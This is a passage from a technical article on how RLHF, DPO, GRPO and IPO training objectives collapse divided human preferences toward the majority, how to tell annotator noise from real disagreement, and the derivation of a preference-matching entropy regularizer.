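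Entropy, −Σ π(y) · log π(y), measures how spread out a distribution is, so the first part rewards variety. The second part rewards answers to which the reference model assigns high probability. Slocum and colleagues observe that a single coefficient, β, sets the weight on both. For the policy to match Plackett–Luce shares with any reference model, the weight on entropy would have to be 1 and the weight on the reference model 0. A small β makes the weight on entropy too small, as in their example, and a β of 1 makes the weight on the reference model too large, as in the analysis by Xiao and colleagues. Both groups propose changing the entropy term separately.

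In an appendix, Xiao and colleagues also discuss small β and note that at β = 0.1 a share above 70% becomes more than 99%, which they call preference collapse too. The disagreement is therefore mostly one of emphasis, but it matters in practice because someone who had read only about small β might raise it to 1. That would fix the problem if the reference model gave both answers equally often, but if it gave A 1% of the time, raising β to 1 would leave A at 1.5% even though 60% of people prefer it.

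### Penalties other than the KL divergence

The KL divergence belongs to a family called f-divergences, which measure distance as

Σ π_ref(y) · f( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

for some convex function f. Choosing f(u) = u · log u gives the usual penalty. Xiao and colleagues argue that no other member of the family restores matching. At the best policy, every answer with positive probability satisfies

r(y) − β · f′( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) = λ,

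where f′ is the derivative of f and λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. (The formula in their paper leaves λ out, but the conclusion survives.) If f is strictly convex, two answers with equal rewards must then have the same ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). So when the public is split 50–50 and the reference model 90–10, the policy stays at 90–10 for every such f and every β.

Even with an even reference, most members of the family miss the vote. GX-Chen and colleagues work out the case in which the two distributions swap places in the divergence, so that the penalty is β · KL(π_ref ‖ π). The best policy is then

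π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For an even reference and β = 1, this formula turns a 60–40 vote into 59.8% for A, which is close, but a 90–10 vote into 82%.

A small β has a much weaker effect with a forward KL penalty. For the 60–40 vote, A gets 89% of answers at β = 0.1, compared with 98.3% under the usual penalty. At β = 0.01, A gets 98.8%, while the usual penalty would produce B about once in 4 × 10¹⁷ answers. B's share shrinks roughly in proportion to β instead of exponentially. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the direction of the divergence matters less for diversity than β, the rewards and the reference probabilities do. The direction still seems to matter a good deal for whether B survives at all, though B's share at β = 0.01 is only about 1%, despite getting 40% of the vote.

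The swapped divergence matters in practice because a widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), contains it. GRPO, which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores them, then subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that where training settles, GRPO's KL penalty acts like KL(π_ref ‖ π). This is perhaps an accident, since its designers meant to estimate the usual divergence.

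Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect on minorities. Suppose a group consists of one A and one B. After rescaling, A's score is 1 and B's is −1, whether the reward gap was 0.04 or 4. With groups of two and a fixed reward model, the probability of the higher-scoring answer settles at

½ · ( 1 − β + √( (1 − β)² + 4β · π_ref(A) ) ).

The vote margin does not appear in this formula, so with β = 0.04 and an even reference, A gets 98.0% whether the vote is 51–49 or 99–1. In very large groups A gets 99.96%. The reference model offers little protection, since A gets at least 96% in groups of two as long as its reference probability is above zero. GRPO thus again behaves like the unpenalized objective, in which two people out of a hundred can reverse a near-certain outcome.

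Replacing the reward model with fresh votes would only partly solve the problem. If a randomly chosen person judged each pair, A would win 60% of the comparisons, and β in the formula would be divided by 0.2, the margin between wins and losses. At β = 0.04, A would still end up with 91%. Vojnovic and Yun show that without the division by the standard deviation, and with the ordinary KL penalty, the optimum is essentially the same as in standard RLHF.

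### Unanimous records and IPO

So far the reward gap has been finite. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when everyone in the record prefers A. Bradley–Terry can then fit the data only with an infinite gap, which stays infinite when divided by β. The optimal policy therefore gives B zero probability, no matter how strong the KL penalty is.

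A small sample from a divided population can be unanimous. If 60% of people prefer A and three of them vote, the vote is unanimous 28% of the time, and in almost a quarter of those cases the winner is B. With one vote per pair, the usual arrangement, the result is always unanimous. DPO is vulnerable to this because it fits the policy directly to the recorded votes. For a pair that one person has judged, the DPO loss keeps falling as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero.

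Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that the longer procedure holds up better because its reward model underfits. Developers restrain the rewards, which kept the gap for a unanimous vote at about 3.9 in the earlier example. How much this helps again depends on β. With an even reference, that gap produces odds of 49 to 1 against B when β = 1, but about 10¹⁷ to 1 when β = 0.1, so the model would almost never choose B even though the gap is finite.

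The argument also treats each pair separately, but a language model shares its parameters across all pairs, so conflicting votes on similar answers keep its probabilities from becoming extreme, much as they do in a reward model. This may be why DPO works in practice at all. Still, the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes DPO as highly sensitive to β, especially when the quality of the recorded pairs varies.

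Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' reply is identity preference optimization (IPO). It replaces the log-odds of the vote, which have no upper limit, with the vote share itself, which cannot exceed 1. An answer's score is its average preference share against answers drawn from a comparison distribution μ, and the best policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( share(y, μ) / β ) / Z.

If μ contains A and B equally often and an answer ties with itself, A's average share is 0.55 and B's is 0.45. With an even reference and β = 0.1, A gets 73% of the probability. If the vote for A is unanimous, the averages rise to 0.75 for A and fall to 0.25 for B, and A gets 99.3% at β = 0.1 and 62% at β = 1. The penalty therefore still has an effect when the vote is unanimous, where it had none before.

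For each recorded vote, let h be log(π(winner)/π_ref(winner)) − log(π(loser)/π_ref(loser)). DPO's training loss keeps decreasing as h grows. IPO's training loss is (h − 1/(2β))², which is lowest at the finite value h = 1/(2β) and rises equally for values the same distance above or below it.

IPO avoids infinite gaps, but it isn't designed to match vote shares. When the reference model gives both answers equal probability, IPO happens to come close at β = 0.25, turning 60–40 into 59.9% and 80–20 into 77%, but at β = 0.01 it turns 60–40 into 99.995%. Like the Borda score, IPO also depends on which answers people compare. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that no fixed comparison distribution guarantees the Condorcet winner the highest probability, although a distribution suited to the particular votes can.

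Chen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, sampling more of the better answers makes IPO's policy more extreme. Suppose A and B, split 60–40, both beat a third answer J every time. Because A and B do equally well against J, comparisons with J shrink the difference between their scores. Counting only A and B, at β = 0.05 with an even reference, the policy splits 88–12 if J never appears in μ, 73–27 if J makes up half of μ and 55–45 if it makes up nine tenths. A developer who collects comparisons between strong answers to make good use of annotators' time will widen the majority's lead.

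IPO's penalty gives only limited control over the policy, because its loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two recorded answers. Both could lose probability to some third text in the same proportion without changing the loss. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that models trained with DPO and IPO on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness got markedly worse at unrelated tests of common sense and mathematics, and attributes this to a failure of the KL penalty.

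### Stopping early and training again

Another common safeguard is to stop training before the policy reaches the optimum. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as an extra form of regularization. Xiao and colleagues agree that it reduces the bias but argue that it cannot remove the bias, because training still moves the policy toward the wrong target.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the path a policy takes on the way. They study plain reward maximization by idealized gradient ascent, with infinitely small steps and no sampling noise. For two answers, their equation says that the log-odds of A grow at the rate

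2 · q · (1 − q) · (r(A) − r(B)).

Growth slows as A nears certainty but never reverses. Sinha and colleagues conclude that remedies which leave the objective alone only delay collapse. (Their abstract extends this to training with entropy regularization, but the theorem covers expected reward only. With a KL penalty in the objective, the ideal policy is π*, which keeps some probability on B.)

A delay might be enough if the developer stopped training at the right moment. With an even reference, the policy for a 60–40 vote passes 60% at time 2.0, in the equation's own units, and the policy for an 80–20 vote passes 80% at time 2.4. One stopping time can therefore roughly reproduce many different votes, which β = 1 reproduces exactly. But early stopping fails for the same prompts as a fixed β, those with uneven references. If the reference is 10–90, the policy for the 60–40 vote doesn't reach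 60% until time 18.4, about nine times as long. If the reference is 90–10, the policy starts above 60% and moves further away.

Developers also train in repeated rounds, using the latest policy as the next reference model. If they replace the reference completely after each round and the rewards stay the same, every round multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.5^(1/β). Ten rounds at β = 1 then have the same result as one round at β = 0.1. From an even start, the first of those ten rounds raises the probability of A only to 60%, but the last brings it to 98.3%.

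Chen and colleagues analyse a more general version for IPO, in which the current policy also supplies some of the answers that people compare. When updates are aggressive and most comparisons come from the current policy, the policy can oscillate without settling if majorities run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Under the same conditions, it can collapse onto an extreme if the answers have a clear order and majorities never shrink as answers get further apart in that order. Chen and colleagues also identify settings that guarantee convergence, and find similar dynamics for DPO.

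### The coefficients in use

All this would matter little with coefficients near 1, but developers typically use much smaller ones. Slocum and colleagues put the typical range at 0.01 to 0.1, citing papers from 2022 to 2024. Penalties seem to have weakened since then. In early 2025, Vojnovic and Yun gave 0.04 as the default for GRPO in TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library. That October, GX-Chen and colleagues called 0.001 commonly used. Dymetman notes that some 2025 work on long chains of reasoning advocates dropping the penalty altogether.

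At β = 0.001, if the reference model gives both answers equal probability, a 50.1–49.9 vote is enough to give A 98% of the probability. But much of the recent work trains models on tasks with checkable answers, where there is no need to represent people who prefer a wrong answer. A coefficient chosen for mathematics is therefore weak evidence of the one a developer would use for contested questions, unless a single training run covers both.

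The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, because for a given reference model the optimum depends only on reward divided by β. Xiao and colleagues raise this point in their appendix. A reward model that has overfitted its data may exaggerate every gap, and a larger β then corrects for this. With a reference model split evenly between the two answers, β = 2 restores the 60–40 split if the reward model doubles the gaps, and β = 0.1 restores it if the reward model shrinks them to a tenth. Telling whether a published coefficient implies collapse therefore requires knowing how well the reward model's gaps predict real vote shares, and how the reference model divides its answers on questions that divide people.

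## Whether a 60–40 split is noise or disagreement

Even an accurate record of a 60–40 vote doesn't show why 40 people chose B. A model that never gives B serves everyone better if those 40 made a mistake, but if they want something different from the other 60, it never gives them the answer they prefer.

### Five populations, one reward gap

Each of these populations gives A about 60 votes in 100:

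1. Everyone wavers. On any occasion, each person picks A with probability 60%.
2. There are two camps. 60% of people always pick A, and 40% always pick B.
3. People make errors. A is the correct answer, and each labeller independently picks B by mistake 40% of the time.
4. The prompt is ambiguous. The 60% of people who read it one way pick A, and the 40% who read it the other way pick B.
5. Most people accept both answers. 20% want A. The other 80% have no preference, but the form requires a choice, so half of them pick A.

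The reward model's training loss depends only on the vote shares, so the fitted gap is 0.405 for all five populations. With the same β and reference model, the ideal policy is also identical. Collecting more votes of the same kind only makes the estimate of the gap more precise.

The consequences of a given policy are very different, however:

| Population | The model always gives A | The model gives A 60% of the time |
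|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | Everyone gets the answer they lean towards | Everyone gets the mix they would choose themselves |
| Two camps | 40% of people never get the answer they want | Everyone gets the answer they want some of the time |
| Errors | Every user gets the correct answer | 40% of users get the wrong answer |
| Ambiguous prompt | 40% of users get an answer to a question they did not ask | 48% do |
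| Most accept both | Everyone gets an acceptable answer | 8% of users want A and get B |

Losing B is serious if people fall into two camps that prefer different answers, but harmless if the split comes from labeller error or most people accept both answers. If the prompt is ambiguous, neither policy is good, and the model would do better to ask what the user meant or answer both readings.

Wavering, independent errors and arbitrary picks between acceptable answers are all choice noise, because the same person may choose differently next time. Only the two camps want different things. An ambiguous prompt produces votes that look like disagreement, because each person may stick to one reading, which is then part of the hidden context behind the vote. But everyone might agree if the prompt were clear. Real datasets presumably contain some of each.

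### When majority voting is right

If the 40 votes for B are mistakes, a majority vote corrects them. With n independent labellers who are each right 60% of the time, and n odd, the chance of a correct majority is

Σ C(n, k) · 0.6^k · 0.4^(n−k), summed over all k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k labellers out of n. A majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75% and a majority of 101 about 98%. This is the Condorcet jury theorem, after the French mathematician who published it in 1785.

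If both answers start out equally likely to be correct and each voter is right 60% of the time, each vote for A multiplies the odds that A is correct by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each vote for B divides them by 1.5. A 60–40 result has 20 more votes for A than for B, so the odds are 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. A policy trained with β = 0.05 from an even reference model gives A at exactly these odds. The sharpening that removes a minority would therefore be statistically sound if the votes were independent, fallible judgments about which answer is correct.

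When a 60–40 split comes from two camps that disagree, the arithmetic is the same as for noise, and a random panel of 101 people has a majority for A about 98% of the time. But the result only shows which camp is larger, and asking more people makes it more certain that the smaller camp is outvoted.

Even when the split comes from errors, the result holds only if labellers err independently, and *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) notes that this assumption often fails in practice. Suppose each labeller is right 80% of the time on the two thirds of questions that are easy, but only 20% of the time on the third that are misleading. Average accuracy is still 60%. But a majority of 101 labellers is right on nearly all the easy questions and wrong on nearly all the misleading ones, so its accuracy is 67%, not 98%.

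Resnick and colleagues argue that scoring a software classifier against the majority vote of human raters is justified only if the question has an objective answer and a mistake does the same harm whether the case is obvious or borderline. Whether a tumour is present has an objective answer, but two people can disagree about whether a joke is funny without either being wrong. If either condition fails, they recommend scoring the classifier against one rater at a time and averaging the scores.

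Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place labelling tasks on a scale from those like counting the words in a document, where a deviating label is a mistake, to those like identifying sexist language, where people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. They also warn against using detailed rules to eliminate disagreement. They describe a study of television violence in which researchers achieved high agreement with a scheme that put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

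### One wavering person or many different ones

The Bradley–Terry formula fits both a single person who wavers and a group of people whose preferences differ, and researchers have interpreted the theory behind it both ways.

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone first modeled one observer comparing two objects repeatedly. Each object makes a slightly different impression each time. These impressions follow a bell curve, and the observer picks whichever object makes the stronger impression at that moment. Thurstone called this Case I. In Case II, he applied the same equation to a group of people who each judge once, assuming that impressions vary across the group in the same way as they vary for one observer over time.

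R. Duncan Luce's *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959) was about the choices of individuals. Luce assumed that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. The probability of choosing an option is then proportional to some positive number attached to it. Writing that number as exp(r) gives the Plackett–Luce formula.

In 1974, the economist Daniel McFadden derived the same formula by assuming that each person has a fixed preference but the researcher observes only some of the reasons for it. A person's utility from answer A is r(A) + ε(A), where ε(A) is the effect of personal tastes the researcher cannot see. If these terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, the difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution, so the share of people who choose A over B is σ(r(A) − r(B)).

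This derivation doesn't depend on how long a person keeps the same ε. If people draw new values for each choice, each person picks A 60% of the time. If they draw values once and keep them for life, 60% of people always pick A and 40% always pick B. A reward gap of 0.405 can therefore mean that each person slightly prefers A, or that many people strongly prefer A and somewhat fewer strongly prefer B.

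In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that random choice can express a real preference. They regard someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts as having a weak preference that a developer can reasonably train on. But they point out that random-utility models do not distinguish this case from two others. The person may have no preference and answer only because the task requires it, or the choice may depend on the wording of the question or the order of the options. The paper cites the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

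### What annotators disagree about

Xiao and colleagues swap the sources of two disagreement rates that circulate in this literature. They give 37% as the rate between annotators in the InstructGPT paper and 23% as the rate between annotators and researchers in a paper from Anthropic. The Anthropic paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), reports about 63% agreement, or about 37% disagreement, between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers. That figure comes from a sample of about 320 comparisons, which the researchers suspected was unrepresentative.

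The 23% disagreement rate comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. It describes a separate group of labellers, whose votes the developers did not use for training and who agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. The labellers who produced the training data agreed 72.6% of the time, so they disagreed about 27% of the time. These figures can't be used to tell noise from disagreement, because two people will differ on a 60–40 pair 48% of the time whether each person picks the majority answer with 60% probability or 60% of people always pick it and 40% never do.

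In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes. They obtained the individual labels for two datasets previously available only with aggregated labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the two answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5 in about 12,000 pairs, and Zhang and colleagues took the difference between an annotator's two scores as that annotator's preference. They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

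They then read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, and these were among the most common:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
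| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes. The table makes it hard to treat every minority vote as an error. However, the researchers inferred the causes from the texts and agreed only moderately with each other, with a kappa of just under 0.6 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). More importantly, two answers can differ in length even if no one has a firm preference about length. A person who picks the longer one today might pick the shorter one tomorrow, and nobody in this analysis labelled the same pair twice.

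The second part of the study examined whether reward models' scores reflect disagreement among annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained models based on Meta's Llama 3 8B and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. One model, trained to predict aggregated HelpSteer2 scores, separated the two answers almost as widely when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. Its predicted scores were 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner and 1.22 points apart when they disagreed. The gap was 1.34 points for the most sharply divided pairs, where each answer was significantly preferred by at least one annotator.

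A Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave its preferred answer an average 79% chance of winning when the annotators agreed, and 66% when most of them had called the pair a tie. If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer and β = 0.1, a 66% chance of winning leads the ideal policy to give the preferred answer 99.9% of the time. Training on every individual vote lowered the average from 79% to 67% when the annotators agreed, and from 66% to 58% for the ties. The change helps with the ties, but 67% is low for pairs on which no annotator rejected the majority's choice. The model seems to have become less confident about everything, rather than learning which pairs divide people.

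Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on all the annotators' labels to predict a distribution of scores. These models were better than standard reward models at telling pairs on which annotators diverged from pairs on which they agreed, improving AUROC by 0.16, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Different annotators, different winners

If annotators fall into two camps, the choice of whom to hire can decide which camp is the majority. MultiPref can be used to test this because two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts labeled each pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts on a pair gave different labels 50.1% of the time, although MultiPref's creators had assumed that annotators within a group do not vary.

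To avoid breaking ties, Jha compared the groups only on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%. On another dataset, MT-Bench, the benchmark's creators and recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable items.

Some of these reversals would happen even if experts and crowdworkers had the same preferences. Suppose all four annotators come from one population that splits 82–18 on every pair, with no ties. When both groups of two are unanimous, they would still pick opposite winners about 9% of the time. Attributing the reversals to expertise would require comparing their rate with the rate for random groups of two. The 50.1% figure comes from within one group, so it doesn't have this problem, but it could still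 reflect either noise or disagreement.

Jha also compared the verdicts of three language models with those of both groups. All three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points, so a developer who replaces human labellers with a model still has to choose whose judgement to follow. The models were also noisy, reversing their verdicts on 24% to 45% of the pairs when Jha swapped the order of the two answers.

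### People who accept several answers

When people have to choose between two answers, their choice doesn't show whether they would have been happy with either. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore had people judge answers one at a time. They recruited 20 Malaysians and used a language model to generate 371 prompts from recurring topics in Malaysian online discussions, focusing on situations where cultural, religious or regional background might matter. Filtering left 107. Three participants saw each prompt with three answers from different language models, marked every answer as acceptable or not, and gave a short reason. The year of Malaysia's independence shows how more than one answer can be acceptable. Malaya became independent in 1957, but the federation with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore dates from 1963, so either year is defensible.

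On 85 of the 107 prompts, or 79%, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority of the three raters. Chua and colleagues call this hidden consensus, since a method that keeps only one winner discards the others. Participants accepted 625 of 963 answers, or 65%. If each judgement had been independent, with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-accepted answers anyway. The study therefore shows that these participants accepted almost two answers out of three on average, which a forced choice would have hidden, but not that groups tend to agree on particular alternatives. With only 20 people and deliberately chosen topics, it is weak evidence of how common this is elsewhere.

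### Asking the same person twice

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) define three quantities for each comparison: the vote margin, the share of responses that express no preference, and the amount of stable disagreement between people. They show that anonymous forced choices determine only the margin. After a 60–40 vote, the share without a preference could be anything from 0 to 80%, and the stable disagreement could range from none to the maximum that the remaining share allows.

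Two changes to the questionnaire would determine the missing quantities. One is to let people say that they have no preference. The other is to give some people the same comparison again. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

D_different − D_same = τ/2,

where D_different is how often two different people disagree, D_same is how often one person contradicts their own earlier choice, and τ is the stable disagreement. Formally, τ is the variance across people of the difference between a person's probability of choosing A and their probability of choosing B. With a 60–40 vote, D_different is always 48%. If everyone wavers, D_same is 48% too and τ is zero. In two fixed camps, D_same is zero and τ is 0.96. If people contradicted themselves 32% of the time, τ would be 0.32, a third of its maximum. That would happen, for instance, if half the population chose A 88% of the time and the other half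 chose it 32% of the time.

For the five populations, the two changes would give these results:

| Population | Same choice when asked again | "No preference" when the form offers it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 52% | 0% |
| Two camps | 100% | 0% |
| Errors, made afresh each time | 52% | 0% |
| Ambiguous prompt, fixed readings | 100% | 0% |
| Most accept both | 60% | 80% |

Two pairs of rows remain identical. Telling wavering from error requires checking the answers against the facts, while telling two camps from two readings of the prompt requires clarifying it and asking again, or asking people for their reasons. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar point about the word "helpful". A labeller who always takes it to mean "informative" and one who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive" will both be perfectly consistent.

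Developers rarely ask the same person to judge a comparison twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants did so three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. When their original preference was only slight, they repeated it in 17 of 29 comparisons, or 59%. People who pick their favourite 80% of the time on each occasion would repeat their choice 68% of the time, so the overall result suggests a good deal of choice noise. The 68% is lower than the 73% agreement between different InstructGPT labellers, though those labellers had detailed instructions and a different task. The researchers excluded the slight preferences when testing their models.

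Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two larger datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, by comparing each annotator's ratings of similar prompts. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistency were only noise around a shared opinion, removing it should barely change the averages. The shift could mean that careless annotators lean in one direction, or that the inconsistent annotators hold different views, in which case a filter meant to improve data quality also removes a minority.

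Repeating every comparison would take far too many votes. Saravanan and colleagues' guarantee requires about 15,000 repeated pairs of votes and 61,000 ordinary votes to classify one comparison with 95% confidence, even when its stable disagreement and its share without a preference are both at least 0.1 from the chosen cut-offs. Such guarantees are conservative. In their simulations, 512 ordinary votes plus at most 64 repeats and 64 votes with a "no preference" option were enough to tell well-separated cases apart. But most training sets have one vote per comparison, so a realistic version would repeat a small sample of comparisons and estimate the noise for whole types of prompts.

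### Hidden types and the value of a third answer

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that a developer can't find the camps from how votes vary across many different comparisons if each person votes on only one pair. They assume that a person's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, such as length or formality, and that the weights w differ between people. Each person chooses according to Bradley–Terry with their own weights.

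The proof is a counterexample. Let half the population have weights w and the other half have the opposite weights, −w. For any pair of answers whose features differ by some vector v, the share choosing the first is

½ · σ(w · v) + ½ · σ(−w · v) = ½,

because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). Every comparison splits 50–50, however strongly the two halves feel. A population in which nobody cares about anything would produce the same votes, and no amount of data can distinguish the two.

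A third answer changes this. Take a long, a medium and a short answer, with lengths coded as 1, 0 and −1, and let half the people have a weight of 3 on length and the other half −3. Any two of these answers still split 50–50. But when people choose among all three, about 48% pick the long answer, 48% the short one and 5% the medium one, whereas people without preferences would pick each a third of the time. (Choices among three answers also reveal first-choice shares, which pairwise votes do not determine.)

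Chidambaram and colleagues take the general theorem from a 2012 paper by the economist Jeremy Fox and co-authors. If each of infinitely many people makes one choice among at least three answers, the choices determine the whole distribution of weights. The theorem requires that the answers' features vary freely around zero, that people's weights be unrelated to the answers they see, and that the distribution not have extremely heavy tails. With only two answers at a time, determining the distribution takes many varied votes from each person, and more as the number of features grows.

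A simulation tested EM-DPO, an algorithm that alternates between estimating which personality each user has and training a separate model for each personality. There were three personalities, two with exactly opposite tastes, and each simulated user made one choice. With two options per choice, EM-DPO predicted the preferences of the two opposed personalities with 51.5% and 55% accuracy. With three options, both figures rose to 58.4%, while accuracy for the third personality fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. A version given each user's personality reached 76% and 77% for the opposed pair, so adding a third option closed only a modest part of the gap.

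The rankings by InstructGPT's contractors contained this kind of information, but the loss function broke each ranking into separate pairs.

The theorem assumes that each person has fixed weights, so it counts all variation in the weights w as differences between people. But people who each want long answers on some days and short ones on others would produce the same 48–5–48 split as two fixed camps. If each person chooses only once, there is no way to tell these cases apart without that assumption, however many answers are on offer.

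Shirali and colleagues prove that no method that minimizes an average loss over anonymous votes can reliably estimate how much people's reward gaps vary. This class includes most practical training methods. Pairs of votes from the same person are enough to estimate the variation, but public datasets often lack even these. Jha looked for data to compare groups of annotators and found that HelpSteer2's published scores did not identify the annotators, and that no two people in PRISM had rated the same conversation.

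## The preference-matching regularizer

Suppose a developer has good reason to think a 60–40 split reflects disagreement and wants the policy to preserve it. The KL penalty does so only in special cases, such as β = 1 with an even reference model. Xiao and colleagues looked for a different term to add to the reward that would make the 60–40 policy optimal regardless of the reference model.

They call a policy preference matching if, for every prompt x and answer y,

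π*(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Σ exp(r(x, y′)), summed over all answers y′.

This is the Plackett–Luce formula, with the policy's probabilities in place of people's choices. The definition depends only on the reward model, so a policy can satisfy it perfectly and still misrepresent the voters if the reward model does.

Xiao and colleagues call for matching only on prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on opinion or taste. On a question of fact, a matching policy would repeat the voters' mistakes as often as the voters made them. Xiao and colleagues add that the reward model may generalize badly on some prompts. But the objective does not distinguish opinion from fact, so a developer would have to sort the prompts first.

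### Deriving the regularizer

Take one prompt with k possible answers, where answer i has reward r_i and probability π_i. To each reward we add a regularizer R(π_i), which depends only on that answer's own probability. Training then maximizes

Σ π_i · ( r_i + R(π_i) ), subject to Σ π_i = 1.

We want an R that makes the matching policy optimal for any rewards.

1. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the total. The derivative with respect to π_i must therefore be the same for every answer: r_i + R(π_i) + π_i · R′(π_i) = c.
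2. If the optimum is the matching policy, then π_i = exp(r_i)/Z, where Z is the sum of the exponentials, and so r_i = log π_i + log Z. Substituting this removes the rewards: R(π_i) + π_i · R′(π_i) = −log π_i + c′, where c′ is again the same for every answer.
3. Rewards can be anything, so π_i can take any value between 0 and 1, and we can treat it as a variable π. Differentiating removes the constant and leaves π · R″(π) + 2R′(π) + 1/π = 0, which Xiao and colleagues call the preference matching differential equation.
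4. The first two terms are the second derivative of π · R(π), which must therefore equal −1/π. Integrating twice and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The constants may differ between prompts, but neither changes the best policy. C₁ adds the same amount to every policy's score. Averaging multiplies the last term by π, which cancels the π in it, so the term adds C₂ for each of the k answers, whatever the policy. That leaves −log π, which the training software can compute from the policy without Z or the vote shares.

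Setting C₁ to minus the average reward of the reference model's answers centres the rewards near zero on every prompt, which helps keep training stable. Calculating that average separately for each prompt takes a lot of compute, so a developer can use one average for all prompts instead.

(Step 3 needs at least three answers. With exactly two, other formulas also work, such as −log π + π/2 − π²/3. The extra terms then average to 1/6 under every policy, so the objective is the same apart from a constant.)

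These steps show that a regularizer must have this form if it is to work. To show that it does work, put r(y) = log π*(y) + log Z into the objective:

Σ π(y) · ( r(y) − log π(y) ) = log Z − KL(π ‖ π*).

As with the KL penalty, only the divergence depends on the policy, so the matching policy is the only optimal one. The two halves make up Theorem 1 of the paper.

### An entropy bonus of exactly 1

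The average of −log π(y) over a policy's answers is its entropy. So the objective is the average reward plus the entropy, with a coefficient of exactly 1 on the entropy and no pull towards the reference model. For the 60–40 vote, with B's reward set to 0, it takes these values:

| Probability of A | Average reward | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.203 | 0.693 | 0.896 |
| 60% | 0.243 | 0.673 | 0.916 |
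| 70% | 0.284 | 0.611 | 0.895 |
| 90% | 0.365 | 0.325 | 0.690 |
| 100% | 0.405 | 0 | 0.405 |

The bonus for an answer grows as the answer gets rarer. At 60–40, A has a reward of 0.405 and a bonus of −log 0.6 = 0.511, for a total of 0.916. B has a reward of 0 and a bonus of −log 0.4 = 0.916. The totals are equal, so shifting probability toward either answer gains nothing. B's bonus grows without limit as its probability approaches zero, so the optimum always gives B some probability.

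Training still starts from the reference model, but that model no longer affects where training should end. Under the KL penalty with β = 1, the same vote gave A a probability of 14% when the reference model was split 10–90, and 93% when it was split 90–10. With the entropy bonus, A's probability is 60% in both cases.

Xiao and colleagues also read the objective as a safeguard against errors in the reward. Here, an opponent can lower the rewards within a fixed budget to do as much damage as possible. The opponent lowers rewards most for the answers the policy gives most often, so spreading probability across answers limits the damage. If the budget is a cap on log Σ exp(r(y) − r′(y)), where r is the original reward and r′ is the lowered one, the policy with the best worst case is exactly the preference-matching policy, whatever the size of the budget.

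### Regularizers that depend on the answer

Theorem 2 allows a different regularizer for each answer. That adds very little freedom, since C₂ may now vary between answers but the −log π and the shared C₁ must stay. The KL penalty corresponds to

R(π) = −β · log π + β · log π_ref(y),

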